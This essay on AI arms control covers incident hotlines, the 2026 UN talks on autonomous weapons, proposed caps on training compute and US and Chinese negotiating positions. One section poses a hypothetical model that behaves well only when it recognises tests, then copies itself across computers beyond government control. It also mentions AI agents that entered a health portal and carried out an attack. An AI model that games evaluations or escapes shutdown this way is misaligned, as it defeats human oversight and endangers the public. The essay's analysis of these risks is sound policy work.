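The Incidents at Sea Agreement has also outlasted the arms limits signed alongside it. The American and Soviet navies signed it in May 1972, a day before their leaders signed the first limits on strategic weapons. The limits on offensive missiles expired in 1977 and those on missile defences ended in 2002, but the American and Russian navies still held their yearly review in 2021. The two countries have continued to notify each other of missile launches since New START expired.

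Limits don't always last either. Because they feared Russia, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A state that feels threatened has more to gain by dropping a limit than by ending notifications, which may explain why notifications often last longer.

### The code for outer space

Disagreement over limits can also stop communication from starting. In 2008 the European Union proposed a voluntary code of conduct for outer space. Under the code, states would have avoided deliberately creating debris and given notice of launches, risky manoeuvres and collisions, but they could still have developed space weapons.

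Russia and China had proposed a treaty that year to ban weapons in space. The United States rejected it, partly because nobody could verify compliance. In July 2015 diplomats from more than 100 countries met in New York to discuss the European code. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa said that any such code needed a mandate from the United Nations, and the effort collapsed.

The code failed largely because the EU wrote it mostly by itself and then asked others to join, which many governments resented. The rival treaty added to the opposition, since its supporters had reason to see the code as a way to avoid negotiating a treaty. Puscas adds that efforts on confidence-building measures for space stalled because states struggled to balance openness against secrecy. Meanwhile, satellite companies developed their own good practice to protect their investments.

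In April 2022 the United States promised not to conduct missile tests that destroy satellites and leave debris in orbit, and more than 30 other states followed. That December, the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea with 155 votes in favor and nine against, including those of China and Russia. The United States gave up little by making the promise, because it had already shown in 2008 that it could destroy a satellite. The promise shows that a state can sometimes adopt a narrow limit without years of confidence-building first, but the United States has not persuaded its main rivals to do the same.

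### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The best evidence that talking can replace limits comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any of the 128 can block an agreement. According to Puscas, many delegations see taking part in the talks as a confidence-building measure in itself.

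In *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (August 2026), Mei Ching Liu, a researcher in Singapore, explained why states that oppose a treaty might want these talks to succeed.

1. If the expert group failed to agree on the elements of a possible agreement, supporters of a treaty could call the talks deadlocked. They could then move to the General Assembly or to a conference of their own, where opponents would have no veto.
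2. If the group succeeded, leaving would seem to waste a decade of work, and fewer states would follow.
3. The opponents should therefore help the group to succeed, and then agree to more talks that fall short of negotiating a treaty.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. In October, 163 states backed a call in the General Assembly to negotiate an agreement, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). When the Convention's members met in Geneva in November, around 100 states supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports.

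The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate for two more years of work. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that members agreed to "develop" an agreement because some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The experts will recommend whether the agreement should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that some would see the glass as half empty. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners called the mandate watered down and blamed Russia and the United States.

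The talks in Geneva may not have prevented a treaty that would bind the major powers. The states that wanted a ban on landmines negotiated one outside the Convention in 14 months, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably leave out the countries that lead in building them. The talks have probably delayed an agreement among willing states more than they have delayed one that the United States or Russia would accept.

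The US–China channel for AI incidents is less likely to displace work on limits. Diplomats who spend two years discussing a text in Geneva could have spent that time negotiating a treaty elsewhere, but nobody in Washington or Beijing has set aside a draft limit on AI to staff a hotline. The channel could still do harm later if the two governments cited it as a reason to refuse limits.

### When a warning comes too late

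Some researchers think communication between states doesn't address the main danger, because a very capable AI model might act by itself, whereas a tank or a missile normally does nothing until someone gives an order.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model that is far better than people at planning and breaking into computers, and has aims its developers did not intend. It behaves well in tests because it can tell that they are tests. Once in use, it copies itself to computers around the world. A notice to the rival state would help only if the developers discovered this and told their government early enough for the rival to act. OpenAI took 54 days to find that one of its agents, far less capable than this imagined model, had entered an Australian health portal. By the time a warning arrived, the model might be running in both countries, with neither government able to shut it down.

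This could still happen even if the case for communication is entirely correct. The two governments would believe each other's notices and neither would mistake an accident for an attack, but the competition that produced the model would have continued undisturbed.

How much this objection matters depends on the size of each danger. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of a catastrophic war over a misread AI incident and a 3% chance that a model escapes control with equally bad results. A channel that halves the first danger lowers the total from about 4% to 3.5%. If the two figures are swapped, the same channel lowers it to 2.5%. Nobody knows the actual figures, and much of the disagreement between people who want channels and people who want limits is about them.

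A channel could somewhat reduce the danger of an escaped model. Smaller failures will probably come before a disastrous one, and a frank report of a model that deceived its developers might persuade a rival to test its own models for the same behaviour. Help can also cross borders. According to Xiao, an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai helped Hugging Face contain the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. But governments can learn from a failure only if it leaves them able to act, and they must be willing to slow down when they hear of it.

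### What a limit would require

People who take this danger most seriously want states to stop or slow the training of the most advanced AI models. They usually propose a limit on the computation that may go into one model, like the one in the draft treaty on superintelligence. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how such a limit would end if the NATO countries and China signed it. The limit would slow progress without stopping it, because developers would still find better algorithms and data.

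Most earlier treaties offer little guidance on when an agreement should end. Finke looked at agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none with specific conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly deal with members that want to leave early. For AI, the members could raise the ceiling after a fixed number of years, or when a council of experts agreed that methods for controlling advanced models worked. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. An expert council could judge safety better, but governments might not accept its judgment, and companies would have a strong incentive to meet its conditions only formally.

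Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would set the conditions for going further. A member could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to leave and respond before it was finished. The clause also shows that a limit needs communication, because a member that left without notice would cause the alarm that notices are meant to prevent.

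Enforcement is the weak point. Some proposals would give each side a digital key to the other's AI chips, so that either could halt both programmes. Finke assumes no such system exists. Without one, a powerful state would comply mainly to protect its reputation, which seems a weak restraint if it thinks the winner of the race will dominate the world.

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, explains why such limits are harder to agree on than notifications. In an exchange among American and Chinese experts (Sisson, *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*), he points out that military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, and that an observer can hardly tell which military drones use AI at all. The openness needed to find out might expose secrets, which could deter one or both governments from an agreement.

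Kahl therefore proposes steps that neither side would regret even if they led nowhere. They include advance notice of exercises with drone swarms, followed by a report on any safety lessons, and a rule that a human must approve any use of weapons when the two forces meet in peacetime. The two governments would also promise never to use AI to fake messages on their official channels and agree on ways to confirm that a voice or text is genuine. Such checks could help a channel last, because an official who suspects that the voice on the line is synthetic may ignore a true warning.

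These are good reasons to start with communication, but they don't answer the objection about unsafe AI. The difficulty of negotiating limits doesn't make a notice any more useful against an uncontrollable model. If that danger is large and near, the two governments need to work on limits while they set up the channel, rather than wait to see whether it succeeds.

### Chinese views of the next step

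A ceiling on the size of training runs would bind the United States first, because it has far more chips. That would give China time to catch up with American models, which are about seven months ahead by an estimate that Finke cites. Still, Beijing has objected to measures that could hold back its own progress. McGuire's version of the ceiling would constrain China more than the United States, which shows why Beijing is wary.

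In the UN talks, China has said since 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defines them very narrowly, as weapons that nobody can stop once they are launched and that keep learning on their own. Almost no military would want such a weapon, and a ban on use would still leave states free to develop it.

Chinese scholars are more open to limits than their government, but would start in a different place from the Americans. In a reply to Sisson, Sun Chenghao treats advance notice of deployments as a way to restrain the arms race, and expects technical agreements to stay fragile without political trust and, eventually, law. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues, Sun advises the two countries to build on principles they already share before they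 begin detailed military talks. They could, for example, ask Britain, France and Russia to accept human control of nuclear weapons. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic and would look for narrower red lines that both sides could accept.

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend nearly the reverse, starting with technical exchanges and leaving red lines until later. Xiao's suggestions fall somewhere between the two and include the emergency contact points, a technical working group and voluntary lists of cyberattacks that neither country should carry out. Xiao also asks governments not to announce new sanctions just before a meeting, and admits that Beijing has not said publicly what it wants from the talks, which has left Washington to shape much of the agenda.

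The two approaches can go ahead at the same time. Officials can agree on who answers the telephone while their leaders discuss which uses of AI to rule out, provided that neither government insists on its own preferred first step before it will take the other's.
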